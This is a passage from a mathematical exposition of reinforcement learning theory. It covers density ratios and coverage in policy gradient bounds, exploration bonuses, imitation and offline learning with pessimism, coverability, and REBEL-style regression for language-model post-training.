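The density ratio now multiplies the permanent misfit, while κ still multiplies the sampling error. This separation is useful because more data reduces only the sampling error. If the linear model is exact, the permanent misfit is zero, and the ratio disappears from the bound as long as it is finite.

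How much the step loosens the bound depends on where the misfit lies. Suppose the best fit is off by 0.01 everywhere. Both the transfer error and the approximation error are then 0.0001, and with γ = 0.9 the transfer error contributes 0.1 to the suboptimality. With a worst-case ratio of 9, the cruder bound gives 0.95. The extra factor of 9.5 is the product of √9, for the ratio, and √10, because the learner might leave the restart states. If the entire misfit were in the worst-covered state, the factor of √9 would be correct.

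*Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) replaces the assumptions about how well each update can be fitted with the weaker assumption that a policy's suboptimality is at most a constant times the best first-order improvement available within the policy class, plus a small error. Agarwal and colleagues prove a condition of this form for the class of all policies, and the constant in their proof is a worst-case density ratio. The weaker assumption can cover more policy classes, but its constant may still depend on that ratio.

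### The factor for the number of actions

Agarwal and colleagues also analyse a variant called Q-NPG, which fits action values with the uncentred features φ. For this variant they measure the transfer error on the comparator's states with uniformly random actions. Converting action values into advantages involves two errors, one at the comparator's actions and one at the learner's. Since a uniform choice gives each action a probability of 1/m, the mean squared error under any other choice of actions is at most m times as large. Each of the two errors therefore contributes at most √(mε_transfer), and together they contribute

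2√(mε_transfer) = √(4mε_transfer).

The sampling error is also multiplied by 4m under the square root. This makes both terms 2.8 times larger with two actions and 20 times larger with a hundred.

Fitting advantages directly avoids this factor, but its κ depends on how the policy develops. Take a single state with two actions, where the comparator always takes the first and the learner takes it with probability p. Centring makes the first action's features proportional to 1−p and the second's to −p. Measured against the learner's own choices, κ is

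(1−p)² / (p(1−p)² + (1−p)p²) = (1−p)/p.

κ reaches 99 when p is 0.01. If ν instead picks the first action of each episode uniformly, κ becomes 2(1−p)²/((1−p)² + p²), which never exceeds 2. This is one reason the analysis lets the designer choose a starting action as well as a starting state. Q-NPG doesn't have this difficulty, because its features stay the same and its κ can be calculated once.

### What the bound costs in samples

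If each update takes N small gradient steps, with one sample per step, ε_stat falls as 1/√N, so the sampling term in the suboptimality falls only as N^(−1/4). The sampling term gains another factor of 1/√(1−γ) because the returns used in the fit can be as large as 1/(1−γ).

For a suboptimality of ε, with κ and the size of the features and fitted weights held fixed, the learner needs

- about 1/((1−γ)²ε²) updates,
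- about 1/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) samples for each update, and
- about 1/(1−γ) steps for each sample.

The product is 1/((1−γ)¹¹ε⁶), the figure Barua and Khodadadian list for this analysis. Halving ε multiplies it by 64. If the faster 1/N rate of ordinary least squares applies, the exponent of ε drops from six to four.

Later work has greatly reduced the number of samples needed. In the same list, a 2023 analysis of log-linear policies by Yuan and colleagues needs about 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²) samples, and its guarantee covers the last policy instead of the best one. Barua and Khodadadian's own result is for tabular problems with S states, A actions and H steps, where the learner can query any state and action at any step. Natural policy gradient then needs about SAH⁴/ε² queries, ignoring logarithms, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

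This number comes from the structure of their hard problems. From each ordinary state, every action has a chance of roughly 1/H of leading to a permanent reward. In each state and at each step, one action's chance may be slightly higher, by 2α. Missing that action throughout an episode lowers the expected return by about αH², so α has to be about ε/H² for the loss to reach ε. Detecting such a difference takes roughly (1/H)/α² = H³/ε² queries, and the learner has to repeat this for SAH combinations of state, action and step.

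The bound contains no density ratio because the learner samples all state–action pairs uniformly. The ratio of any distribution to the uniform one is at most the number of state–action pairs, SA, and the number of samples needed depends on SA instead. Uniform sampling is therefore impractical when there are too many states to list.

### Building coverage by exploration

So far the designer has supplied ν. The algorithm in *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) builds its own covering distribution when every episode must begin in the same state. It keeps all the policies from earlier rounds and averages their visitation distributions. To draw a starting state from this average, the learner picks an old policy at random and follows it for a random number of steps. It then switches to the policy it is evaluating.

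In each round, the learner adds a bonus of 1/(1−γ) to the reward for any state and action whose features the earlier policies cover poorly, meaning that φᵀΣ⁻¹φ exceeds a threshold. Σ is now the sum of the feature products from all rounds, and in the tabular case φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is roughly one over the number of visits. The learner then runs natural policy gradient on the reward plus the bonus. Either the resulting policy reaches poorly covered states and actions, which improves the coverage, or it collects little bonus and must be competitive on the real reward. On the 50-state chain, each round can extend the covered part to the right, so the learner never has to reach the goal by chance.

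The final guarantee doesn't contain κ or a density ratio:

suboptimality ≤ ε + √(2mε_transfer)/(1−γ).

The transfer error remains, but it is averaged over the states the comparator visits. This helps if the designer merges similar states to make the problem smaller. Suppose γ is 0.9, and merged states disagree by 0.2 in a region where the comparator spends 0.01 per cent of its time and agree everywhere else. The disagreement adds 0.04 to the bound. In the usual guarantee, which is based on the worst state, it adds 20, twice the largest possible return.

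However, the number of samples grows like 1/ε¹¹. *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal, 2021) reduces this to 1/ε³ with an algorithm called COPOE. The algorithm recomputes the bonus only when the coverage has grown substantially. It can also reuse data for many successive policies, because small steps keep those policies similar.

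Their proof handles the two parts of the estimation error differently. It calls a state known if the earlier policies cover the features of all its actions well. For the permanent misfit, they prove an advantage-transfer lemma. Let A be the learner's advantage in the problem with bonuses, let A° be the advantage according to the best linear fit, and let ℰ be half that fit's mean squared action-value error on the comparator's states with uniformly random actions. Over the known states,

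E_{d*,π*}[|A − A°|] ≤ 2√(2mℰ).

The proof bounds the same two action-value errors as for Q-NPG. Both use the comparator's states from the start, so no state ratio appears.

Applying the lemma requires a comparator that does not move through unknown states, so the proof uses one that follows the real comparator until it reaches an unknown state and then stays there. This altered comparator visits each known state at most as often as the real one does, so the density ratio of the altered comparator to the real one is at most 1 on known states. Replacing the real comparator with the altered one therefore never increases the known states' contribution to the average of a nonnegative error.

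The bound on the sampling error doesn't involve κ. COPOE biases its action-value estimates so that, on known states, they are too low by an amount between zero and the bonus. When we convert these errors into advantage errors, the error at the learner's actions enters with a minus sign, so we can drop it. The remaining error is at most the comparator's average bonus. The comparator would collect the same bonus in the problem the learner is solving, so the two cancel. This leaves only the bonus along the learner's own path, where the learner collects data, and the average of that bonus over N rounds shrinks like 1/√N.

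Methods that compute values by working backwards can reach a rate of 1/ε² when the linear model is exact, but their guarantees require the model's errors to be small in every state. Zanette and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can achieve this rate with a guarantee that depends only on transfer error.

Exploration guided by features also can't detect every failure of the linear model. In the three-state example, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is the same for all three states once the learner has visited the first two equally often. The third state therefore counts as known as soon as the others do, and no bonus ever directs the learner there. If that state's true value is 7 and the fit predicts 5.66, the learner may never detect the error.

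## Advantages of the optimal policy: imitation and fixed datasets

Most of the guarantees so far rely on estimates of the learner's own advantages, and their density ratios compare the comparator's states with the training states. The performance difference lemma also has a mirror form, which averages the comparator's advantages, A*, over the learner's states. The ratio then compares the learner's states with the training states, so it equals 1 if the learner trains in the states it visits itself. The learner can't estimate A* from its own returns alone, so it needs either an expert who reveals something about A* or recorded data from which to estimate it.

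### The reversed bound

Let f(s, a) be an estimate of A*(s, a), and let e = f − A* be its error. In each state the learner takes the action â with the highest f, while the comparator, an optimal policy, takes a*. Since A*(s, a*) is zero, the learner's loss in state s is

−A*(s, â) = A*(s, a*) − A*(s, â)

= [f(s, a*) − f(s, â)] + e(s, â) − e(s, a*)

≤ e(s, â) − e(s, a*)

≤ |e(s, â)| + |e(s, a*)|.

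The bracket in the second line is never positive, because â has the highest f. Averaging over the learner's states gives

suboptimality ≤ 1/(1−γ) · E_{d^π}[|e(s, â)| + |e(s, a*)|].

If no error exceeds ε, this becomes the worst-case bound 2ε/(1−γ), which Xie and Jiang trace to Singh and Yee (1994). An estimate of Q* works equally well, because adding the same amount to f for every action in a state doesn't change the third line.

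Suppose that, on the two-state machine, f estimates the advantage of staying at i as 0.1 instead of −0.8, and correctly estimates the advantage of crossing as 0. The learner then stays at i forever. The error in f for staying at i is 0.9, so the bound is 9, while the true suboptimality is 8. Errors at j make no difference because the learner never goes there. When the learner estimated the advantages of its own policy, the harmful errors were at j.

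If the training states come from some other distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz step applies as before, with d^π now in the numerator of the ratio:

| Training states | Density ratio | C₂ for this learner |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own | 1 | 1 |
| The comparator's | d^π / d* | 10 |
| A dataset with 1% of its states at i | d^π / data | 100 |

The training data must also contain both actions, a* and â. If the actions in the data are uniformly random, each mean squared error can grow by a factor equal to the number of actions, as it did for Q-NPG.

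### Querying an expert in the learner's own states

In imitation learning, the comparator is an expert, a person or program that already performs the task well. In some methods, such as AggreVaTe, the learner acts and can observe the return the expert would obtain after the learner's action. The learner can then fit f in the states it visits, so the bound has no state ratio.

However, d^π depends on f. If the learner fits f to the states it has visited so far and then acts greedily, the new policy may visit other states, where f is wrong. The bound depends on the error on the new policy's states, but the learner fitted f only to the old ones.

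Online learning deals with this kind of problem. In each round, the learner commits to an estimate f_k, follows it to visit states, and then finds out how large its error was there. For linear fits and squared errors, if the learner refits to the data from all past rounds, its regret shrinks roughly like 1/K over K rounds. So the average suboptimality of the K policies, and hence that of the best one, depends on how well a single function can fit all the states they visited.

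Many experts can only show what they would do. Viano and colleagues study this case: the learner never observes a reward, but it can ask for the expert's action in any state it reaches. It also has a class of candidate value functions that includes the expert's true one. Their algorithm, OVI, learns a policy for an episode of H steps, one step at a time:

1. Follow the policy already learned for the earlier steps, record the states reached at step h, and ask for the expert's action in each.
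2. Find the candidate value function under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the most.
3. Shift the learner's probabilities towards the actions that this function rates highly, and return to the second point.

After enough repetitions, the expert's lead is small under every candidate value function, including the true one. The mirror form then bounds the policy's suboptimality. Learning one step at a time keeps the state distribution fixed, since the states at step h depend only on the policy for earlier steps, which no longer changes. If total reward is at most 1, the number of expert queries OVI needs doesn't depend on the number of states. It is about H⁵/ε⁴ times the logarithm of the number of actions and the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

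### Learning from demonstrations alone

If the expert only provides recordings of its own behaviour, the training states come from d*. A mistake can then take the learner to states the recordings don't cover. In the earlier example with a third state h, which the expert never visits, the detour to h reduces the return by 1.8 if the learner leaves at once and by 18 if it stays.

The ratio d^π/d* is infinite at h, but this need not make the recordings useless. A learner can copy the expert's action probabilities instead of estimating values, which is called behaviour cloning. Let D be the average total variation between the two policies' action choices in the expert's states. The *first* form of the lemma then gives

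suboptimality = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a (π*(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q^π(s, a) ≤ V_max · D/(1−γ).

This bound has no density ratio, although V_max contains a second factor of 1/(1−γ). If the learner makes the detour with probability p and then stays at h, D is 0.1p, the bound is 20p, and the true loss is 18p.

Copying requires a learner that can represent the expert's policy. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that when the learner can do this, the apparent advantage of interactive imitation over behaviour cloning disappears. Viano and colleagues ask what happens when the learner can represent only the expert's values. Values are often easier to represent than the policy, because a value function need not encode how the expert chooses among equally good actions.

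They prove that recordings alone are then not enough. For any number X, they construct problems with two steps, about X states and only two candidate value functions, where every method that uses only recordings needs on the order of X/ε episodes. OVI solves these problems with a single query in a state the expert doesn't visit. They also prove that methods whose action probabilities depend only on candidate values can lose at least 1/4 of a maximum return of 1, even with unlimited recordings.

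A small example shows how such a loss arises. From the starting state, the learner can go left or right. On the left, every action earns 1. On the right, one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and the action that earns 1 differs between two versions of the problem. The expert always goes left. Both candidate functions give left and right the same value, so a policy based on values goes right half the time. There it picks the wrong action at least half the time in one of the two versions, so it loses at least 1/4. Behaviour cloning would go left, and an interactive learner would ask the expert what to do on the right.

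If the expert's own behaviour covers the state space well, recordings are sufficient again, though Viano and colleagues don't consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice. A learner that can represent only the reward function, and not the expert's values, needs on the order of X/ε rounds even with interaction, because rewards identify the good states but not the actions that lead to them.

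Viano and colleagues also tested the methods on four standard control tasks. The expert was a neural network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had layers of between 2 and 64 units. Behaviour cloning and DAgger, an interactive method that copies the expert's actions in the states the learner visits, both performed well with 64 units but got worse as the learner's network shrank. A version of OVI that uses the same policy at every step did best at all sizes. These results support the theory, but the researchers used network size as a stand-in for what a learner can represent, and didn't measure either of the theory's two conditions directly.

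### Fixed datasets and overestimated actions

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It can't ask an expert or try anything new. It can't observe A* or Q* either, but it can check whether an estimate f of Q* is consistent from one step to the next. Let 𝒯f(s, a) be the expected value of the reward plus γ times the highest value of f over actions in the next state. The Bellman error f − 𝒯f is zero everywhere if f is Q*.

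Xie and Jiang bound the suboptimality of the policy π that is greedy for f by

1/(1−γ) · (E_{d*,π*}[𝒯f − f] + E_{d^π,π}[f − 𝒯f]).

Because the learner is greedy for f, the return that f predicts for it at the start is at least as high as the return f predicts for the comparator. So the learner can fall short only if f underestimates the comparator's return or overestimates the learner's. The first term measures the underestimate along the comparator's path, and the second measures the overestimate along the learner's.

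Most of the difficulty comes from the second term. Suppose the dataset records only the comparator's behaviour on the two-state machine, so it contains no example of staying at i. Let f be exact except that it gives staying at i a value of 19 instead of 17.2. The learner then stays at i for ever. The first term is zero. In the second, 𝒯f is 1 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.1, so the Bellman error is 0.9 and the bound is 9. The learner couldn't have detected this error from the data, even though they cover the comparator perfectly.

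This happens systematically, because a greedy learner picks whichever action has the most inflated estimate, and estimates are most often inflated where data are scarce. A guarantee for a naive method has to assume *all-policy coverage*, which means that every policy the method might return has a bounded density ratio to the data, because nobody knows in advance which policy the errors will lead it to return. In Jiang and Xie's basic guarantee for choosing the policy with the highest estimated return, the number of samples needed is proportional to the largest of these ratios.

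### Pessimism

Pessimistic methods penalize estimates that have little support in the data. For example, suppose a problem has a single state, 101 actions and rewards of 0 or 1. The dataset contains 9,900 samples of one action, whose true mean reward is 0.8, and one sample of each of the others, whose true mean rewards are 0.5. About fifty of the rare actions will have earned 1 in their only trial. A learner that picks the action with the highest sample average will choose one of these, and its expected reward will be 0.3 lower than the best action's.

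A pessimistic learner ranks the actions by the lower end of each one's confidence interval. At 95 per cent confidence for all actions together, the margin of error is about 0.02 for the common action and about 2 for each rare one. The lower end is therefore about 0.78 for the common action and at most −1 for each rare one, so the learner picks the common action.

The general argument is short. Let J(π) be a policy's true return and J⁻(π) a lower bound on it, and let the learner choose the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound. Then J(π̂) ≥ J⁻(π̂) ≥ J⁻(π*), so

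J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − J⁻(π*).

The right-hand side involves only the comparator. Poor coverage of other policies doesn't weaken the bound, because a policy with wide margins gets a low J⁻ and can't be chosen by mistake. The data therefore need to cover only the comparator, a condition called *single-policy coverage*. The comparator need not be optimal, so if the data don't cover an optimal policy, the guarantee still holds for the best policy they do cover.

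With many states, the margin for a policy depends on its density ratio to the data, which the learner doesn't know. Jiang and Xie describe a way round this. For each policy, the learner keeps every candidate value function whose Bellman error for that policy is small on the data, and takes J⁻ to be the lowest return that any of them predicts. On the machine, with data from the comparator only, the records fix the comparator's return at 18. Nothing in them limits the value of staying at i, so the lowest prediction for that policy can be zero if the class is rich enough. Poor coverage thus lowers J⁻ automatically. The resulting bound on suboptimality is, up to a constant,

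V_max/(1−γ) · √(C · log(|ℱ||Π|/δ) / n),

where C is the comparator's worst-case ratio to the data, |ℱ| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, n is the number of samples and δ is the accepted chance of failure.

Searching all policies this way is impractical. The PSPI algorithm instead uses the multiplicative update of natural policy gradient, and in each round evaluates the current policy with the most pessimistic candidate that fits the data. Its analysis splits the suboptimality into a regret term, an underestimate along the comparator's path, and an overestimate along the learner's path. Pessimism makes the overestimate term zero or negative, so the bound doesn't require a density ratio for the learner. The PEVI algorithm subtracts a penalty from the estimate for each state and action, and its suboptimality is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the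 comparator's path.

PSPI and PEVI are efficient for linear fits but harder to use with neural networks, where PSPI requires solving a difficult optimization problem and PEVI requires a reliable margin of error for every state and action. Jiang and Xie note that the usual practical substitutes lose the guarantees.

### No dataset covers a tree

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that choosing a better dataset cannot always fix a large ratio. Their example is a tree of depth about 1/(1−γ) in which every action leads to a new branch. Only the leaves give rewards, and each gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability 1/2 + ε.

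With two actions and a depth of 50, there are about 10¹⁵ leaves. Any of them could be the good one, and a sample from one leaf carries no information about another. Finding the good leaf therefore takes on the order of 10¹⁵/ε² samples, even if the learner can choose its data as it goes. The density ratio reflects this difficulty, because in any dataset some leaf has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁵, and a policy that leads to that leaf has a ratio of at least 10¹⁵.

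The class of value functions contains the right function, and the logarithm of its size is only about 35, so the class doesn't cause the difficulty. No method can therefore guarantee efficient learning in all problems without some condition that excludes cases like this one. Chen and Jiang conclude that requiring a small ratio restricts the environment as well as the data.

The result doesn't mean that every problem requires a small ratio. Features that generalize can replace it, as in the example where κ was 2 and the density ratio was infinite. The tree also becomes easy if the data come from the optimal policy, because a pessimistic learner would choose the only leaf in the data. Chen and Jiang exclude this case by fixing the data distribution before an adversary places the good leaf.

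### When a small ratio is not sufficient

Chen and Jiang also prove an upper bound for fitted Q-iteration, a form of approximate value iteration that reuses one dataset. If C is the largest ratio for any policy at any step, about C · log|ℱ|/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) samples are enough for a suboptimality of ε·V_max. The proof requires *Bellman completeness*, which means that for every f in the class, 𝒯f is in the class too. This is much stronger than *realizability*, which only requires the class to contain the true value function. Adding a function to the class can destroy completeness but not realizability.

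The extra condition is needed because each record shows only one of the possible next states. The squared difference between f and a single observed outcome includes the randomness of that outcome, and the amount of randomness depends on f. To subtract this randomness, the learner has to estimate 𝒯f, which it can do only if the class contains a function close to 𝒯f.

Chen and Jiang conjectured that a small ratio and realizability are not sufficient by themselves. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* with the following problem. The learner starts with a choice of two actions. The first leads to a state W with a known reward of 3γ/8 per step. The second leads to a random member of a hidden group of "planted" states. From a planted state, the learner moves with probability α to X, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise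 to Y, which gives no reward. The learner only has to determine whether α is 1/4, which makes the first action better, or 1/2, which makes the second better.

The dataset also contains "unplanted" states, which no policy can reach. They lead to a state Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. The two versions of the problem have these numbers:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
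| α, chance of moving from a planted state to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β, chance of moving from an unplanted state to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of recorded moves that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of recorded moves that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share of recorded moves that end in Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last three rows are the same in both versions, so overall frequencies can't distinguish the versions. The reward at Z differs, but the dataset contains no records from Z, and none are needed because no policy can reach Z. The learner would have to recognize individual states, for example by finding a state that the second action led to and that also appears elsewhere in the data with its next state. Such repetitions are rare when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states. With fewer, the expected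 loss can be a constant fraction of the largest possible return.

Yet two of the usual conditions hold. No policy has a ratio above 16, and the class has two functions, one for each version, each giving the correct values for every policy in its version. Setting the reward at Z to α/β gives planted and unplanted states the same value, so the values can't be used to tell which states are planted. But the class is far from complete, because applying 𝒯 in version 1 to the function for version 2 gives different results for planted and unplanted states. A complete class would therefore need a function for every possible choice of planted states, and the logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to S.

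The useless unplanted states cause the difficulty, which Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. A density ratio measures only whether the data contain enough of what policies visit, not whether they also contain useless states. If the dataset contained only reachable states, α would be easy to estimate. A learner that could act would also have no trouble, since a few dozen attempts at the second action would distinguish 1/4 from 1/2. Restarts would also help because, as Foster and colleagues note, a small ratio is sufficient for approximate policy iteration when episodes can begin from the data distribution and the class contains every policy's values.

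Removing unreachable states from the data doesn't solve the problem completely. In a second construction, the data come from a mixture of real policies, and the number of samples must still grow either with a power of S or exponentially in the ratio or in 1/(1−γ). Realizability is enough under a stronger form of coverage, in which the data also cover the possible next states after every state and action, as Li required for restarts. The first construction violates this condition at Z.

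Pessimism has a similar limit. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) considers data that cover only the optimal policy, with a density ratio of at most 2. The function class has four members, contains Q* and is Bellman complete. At the start, one of two actions gives a slightly larger reward, by Δ, and leads to a region where the recorded behaviour goes on to receive a reward of 1. After the other action, the recorded behaviour receives no further reward, and trying anything else would be risky. Both regions have the same optimal value, so the value functions don't help to tell them apart.

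Any method needs on the order of min(√S, 1/Δ²) samples to reliably avoid losing about half a unit of reward. If Δ is 0.001 and there are enough states, that means about a million samples. Normally, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only Δ. This lower bound does not apply to Jiang and Xie's guarantee for pessimism, which makes the stronger assumption that the class contains the values of every policy under consideration.

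### Coverability

The tree has no good data distribution, but many other problems do. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, turn this difference into a property of the environment. For problems with a fixed number of steps, let d_h^π be the distribution of states and actions at step h. The *coverability* of the problem is the smallest worst-case ratio that any choice of data distributions could achieve for all policies:

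C_cov = min over μ of max over π, h, s and a of d_h^π(s, a)/μ_h(s, a).

C_cov has an equivalent formula that doesn't involve data. At each step h, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. C_cov is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest. If some μ_h achieves a ratio of C, then the highest probability for each pair is at most C·μ_h(s, a), so these probabilities sum to at most C. Choosing μ_h in proportion to the highest probabilities gives a ratio equal to their sum.

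On the tree, a policy can reach any leaf with certainty, so the sum is the number of leaves. In general, C_cov is at most the number of states times the number of actions, which is 150 for a chain with 50 states and three actions. It can be far smaller than this limit. If a game has 20 hidden positions and four actions but produces millions of different images, C_cov is at most 80 as long as each image identifies its position. Background changes that the player can't influence don't raise C_cov.

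Offline learning needs data from a good μ. Xie and colleagues prove that for online learning it is enough that a good μ *exists*. The learner doesn't have to know it or search for it. Their result concerns GOLF, an algorithm that Jin and colleagues published in 2021. Before each episode, GOLF keeps the candidate value functions that are consistent with all the data so far, picks the one that predicts the highest return, and acts greedily for it. If the class is Bellman complete and total reward is at most 1, the average suboptimality over T episodes is at most about

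H · √(C_cov · log|ℱ| / T),

ignoring logarithms of T, H and the chance of failure.

GOLF is optimistic rather than pessimistic. The true Q* stays among its candidates, so the highest predicted return is at least the optimal return. Underestimating the comparator's return therefore does not add to the learner's suboptimality, which can come only from overestimating the return along the learner's own path. That overestimate is the dangerous error offline, but an online learner follows that path and collects the data that correct it.

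What remains is a density ratio between the learner's present and its past. Let d_t be the distribution in episode t at a given step, D_t the sum of the distributions in all earlier episodes, and e_t the Bellman error of the chosen function. Multiplying and dividing by √D_t and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_t E_{d_t}[e_t] ≤ √(Σ_t Σ_{s,a} d_t²/D_t) · √(Σ_t Σ_{s,a} D_t e_t²).

The second factor is at most about √(T log|ℱ|), because GOLF discards any function with large squared errors on past data. The first factor could be infinite, since D_t is zero for any new state and action. Xie and colleagues therefore count the early visits to each state and action separately, which adds at most 2C_cov in total at each step. After those visits, the sum of d_t/D_t for a given state and action grows only like log T, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The remaining factor of d_t is at most the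 highest probability of reaching that state and action, and these probabilities add up to at most C_cov. The first factor is then about √(C_cov log T).

The argument needs completeness because it relies on squared Bellman errors. Xie and colleagues left open whether coverability and realizability are enough online. They also prove that single-policy coverage, though useful offline, does not make online learning efficient. The optimal policy's own distribution always covers it perfectly, even on the tree, where finding the best leaf takes exponentially many episodes.

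## Fitting reward differences in language models

Text has the same structure as Chen and Jiang's tree, with each token leading to a new branch and each complete response forming a leaf. Training can still work because it starts from a model that already gives higher probability to sensible branches. How much this helps depends on a density ratio over whole responses, which can be as small as 5 or larger than 10²⁰.

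Researchers often treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action with reward r(x, y). Each episode then has one step, so the factor 1/(1−γ) becomes 1. No policy affects which prompts arrive, so the learner and the comparator visit the same states and the density ratio for states is also 1. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the average reward of the learner's responses to that prompt, and the suboptimality is the average advantage of the comparator's responses.

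All the difficulty now comes from the actions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²⁴⁹ responses of 53 tokens. Choosing actions uniformly, as the analysis of Q-NPG requires, would almost never produce a readable sentence.

### Regression on pairs of responses

In *REBEL* (2024), Gao, Chang and colleagues propose an algorithm that reduces each round of training to a least-squares fit. Its target is the multiplicative update of natural policy gradient, with the reward in place of the fitted advantage. In logarithms, divided by the step size η, the update is

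(1/η) log[π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] = r(x, y) − (1/η) log Z(x).

A policy that achieves the update therefore also predicts the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute this term, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one equation from the other. Each round of REBEL has three steps:

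1. For each prompt, draw a response y from the learner and a response y′ from a base distribution μ.
2. Obtain the rewards of both.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters so that the log-probability of y changes by η[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] more than that of y′, as nearly as possible in squared error.

The base distribution can be a fixed dataset, such as human-written responses, or the learner itself. If y has reward 2, y′ has reward 1, and η is 1, the odds of y against y′ should rise by a factor of e, about 2.7.

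Gao and colleagues show that natural policy gradient approximately solves the same regression. It replaces the change in log-probability with a linear function of the parameters and solves the resulting problem in one step. That step requires inverting a matrix with one row per parameter, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. REBEL instead takes ordinary gradient steps on the squared error.

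Some later methods keep the regression but drop the pairs. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse the kind of squared-error training used for the Kimi language models. This training subtracts the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, which is slightly lower than the exact term, (1/η) log Z(x). If rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average is 0.5, while the exact term is 0.62 for η = 1 and 0.51 for η = 0.1. Smaller steps (lower η) therefore reduce the bias, and using pairs avoids it.

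### Proof of the bound

Let f(x, y) be the fitted change in log-probability divided by η, and let e(x, y) = f(x, y) − r(x, y) be its error. Assume that in every round the average of [e(x, y) − e(x, y′)]² over new prompts and responses is at most ε. Since the two responses are independent once the prompt is fixed, this average equals

Var_π(e) + Var_μ(e) + (ē_π − ē_μ)²,

averaged over prompts. Here ē_π and Var_π(e) are the mean and variance of the error over the learner's responses to a prompt, and ē_μ and Var_μ(e) are the same for μ.

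Subtracting the learner's average from f gives a fitted advantage, whose error is e(x, y) − ē_π. On the base distribution's responses, the mean square of this error is

E_μ[(e − ē_π)²] = Var_μ(e) + (ē_μ − ē_π)² ≤ ε.

(The published proof bounds the parts separately, which gives 10ε.) Let C be the worst-case ratio, the largest value of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x). The mean squared error on the comparator's responses is at most Cε, so the average estimation error is at most √(Cε). The Cauchy–Schwarz step would give √(C₂ε), which is never larger.

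The estimated gain is small by the regret argument for natural policy gradient. Let b be the largest absolute value of any fitted advantage, and let KL₀ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the comparator from the initial policy. With the best step size, the best of the T policies satisfies

suboptimality ≤ 2b√(KL₀/T) + √(Cε).

Gao and colleagues assume that the learner starts by choosing uniformly among all possible responses, which replaces KL₀ with the logarithm of the number of responses. For responses of 53 tokens, this is about 573. The proof doesn't need the assumption, and no language model starts that way. If the comparator gives each response at most five times the probability that the initial model gives it, KL₀ is at most log 5, or about 1.6.

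Smaller steps require more accurate log-probabilities to reach the same ε, because ε is measured in units of reward and the regression divides changes in log-probability by η. With η = 0.01, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 requires the difference between two responses' log-probability changes to be accurate to about 0.001.

### Why one response must come from the learner

The proof needs ē_π, the average error over the learner's own responses, because an advantage is relative to what the learner would otherwise do. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The base distribution μ produces only a and b, equally often, while the learner produces all three equally often. If both responses in each pair came from μ, the data would never contain c. The fit could then be exact for a and b but raise the probability of c as if its reward were 2, with zero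 regression error.

With η = 1, the next policy would give c two thirds of the time. Repeating the mistake would drive the probability of c towards 1 and the return towards 0, even though a comparator that always gives a has a ratio of only 2. When y comes from the learner, a third of the pairs contain c and each has a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 1.33, which makes the mistake visible.

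REBEL's bound also does not have the factor for the number of actions that appears in Q-NPG's, because REBEL draws two responses to each prompt, one for each policy it has to cover.

Responses can be drawn from another distribution instead of the learner, but the bound then includes a second ratio, the learner's probability of a response divided by the substitute's. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues drew five responses from the learner and paired the best with the worst. For the worst of five alone, this ratio could be large. If the learner gives its single best response with probability 0.1, that response is the worst of five only when all five are the same, so its ratio is 0.1/0.1⁵ = 10,000. But the same response is often the best of five, and the regression uses both members of the pair. The least covered responses are those in the middle of the ranking, which are the best of five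 with 5/16 of their probability under the learner and the worst of five equally often. Together, the two samples therefore cover the learner's responses well.

### How the ratio grows with length

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the comparator makes each token only 1.1 times as likely as μ does, a 500-token response has a ratio of 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. To keep the error term √(Cε) below 0.1, ε would have to be below 2 × 10⁻²³.

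The second-moment ratio grows the same way. If it is 1 + δ for each token, whatever the preceding text, it is (1 + δ)^H for a response of H tokens. With δ = 0.01, this is 145 for 500 tokens and 4 × 10²¹ for 5,000. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same growth in the weights that correct a gradient when the responses come from an older policy. The correction at token t needs only the ratios up to that token. Including the H − t later ratios adds no accuracy and multiplies the variance by a factor that grows like (1 + δ)^(H−t).

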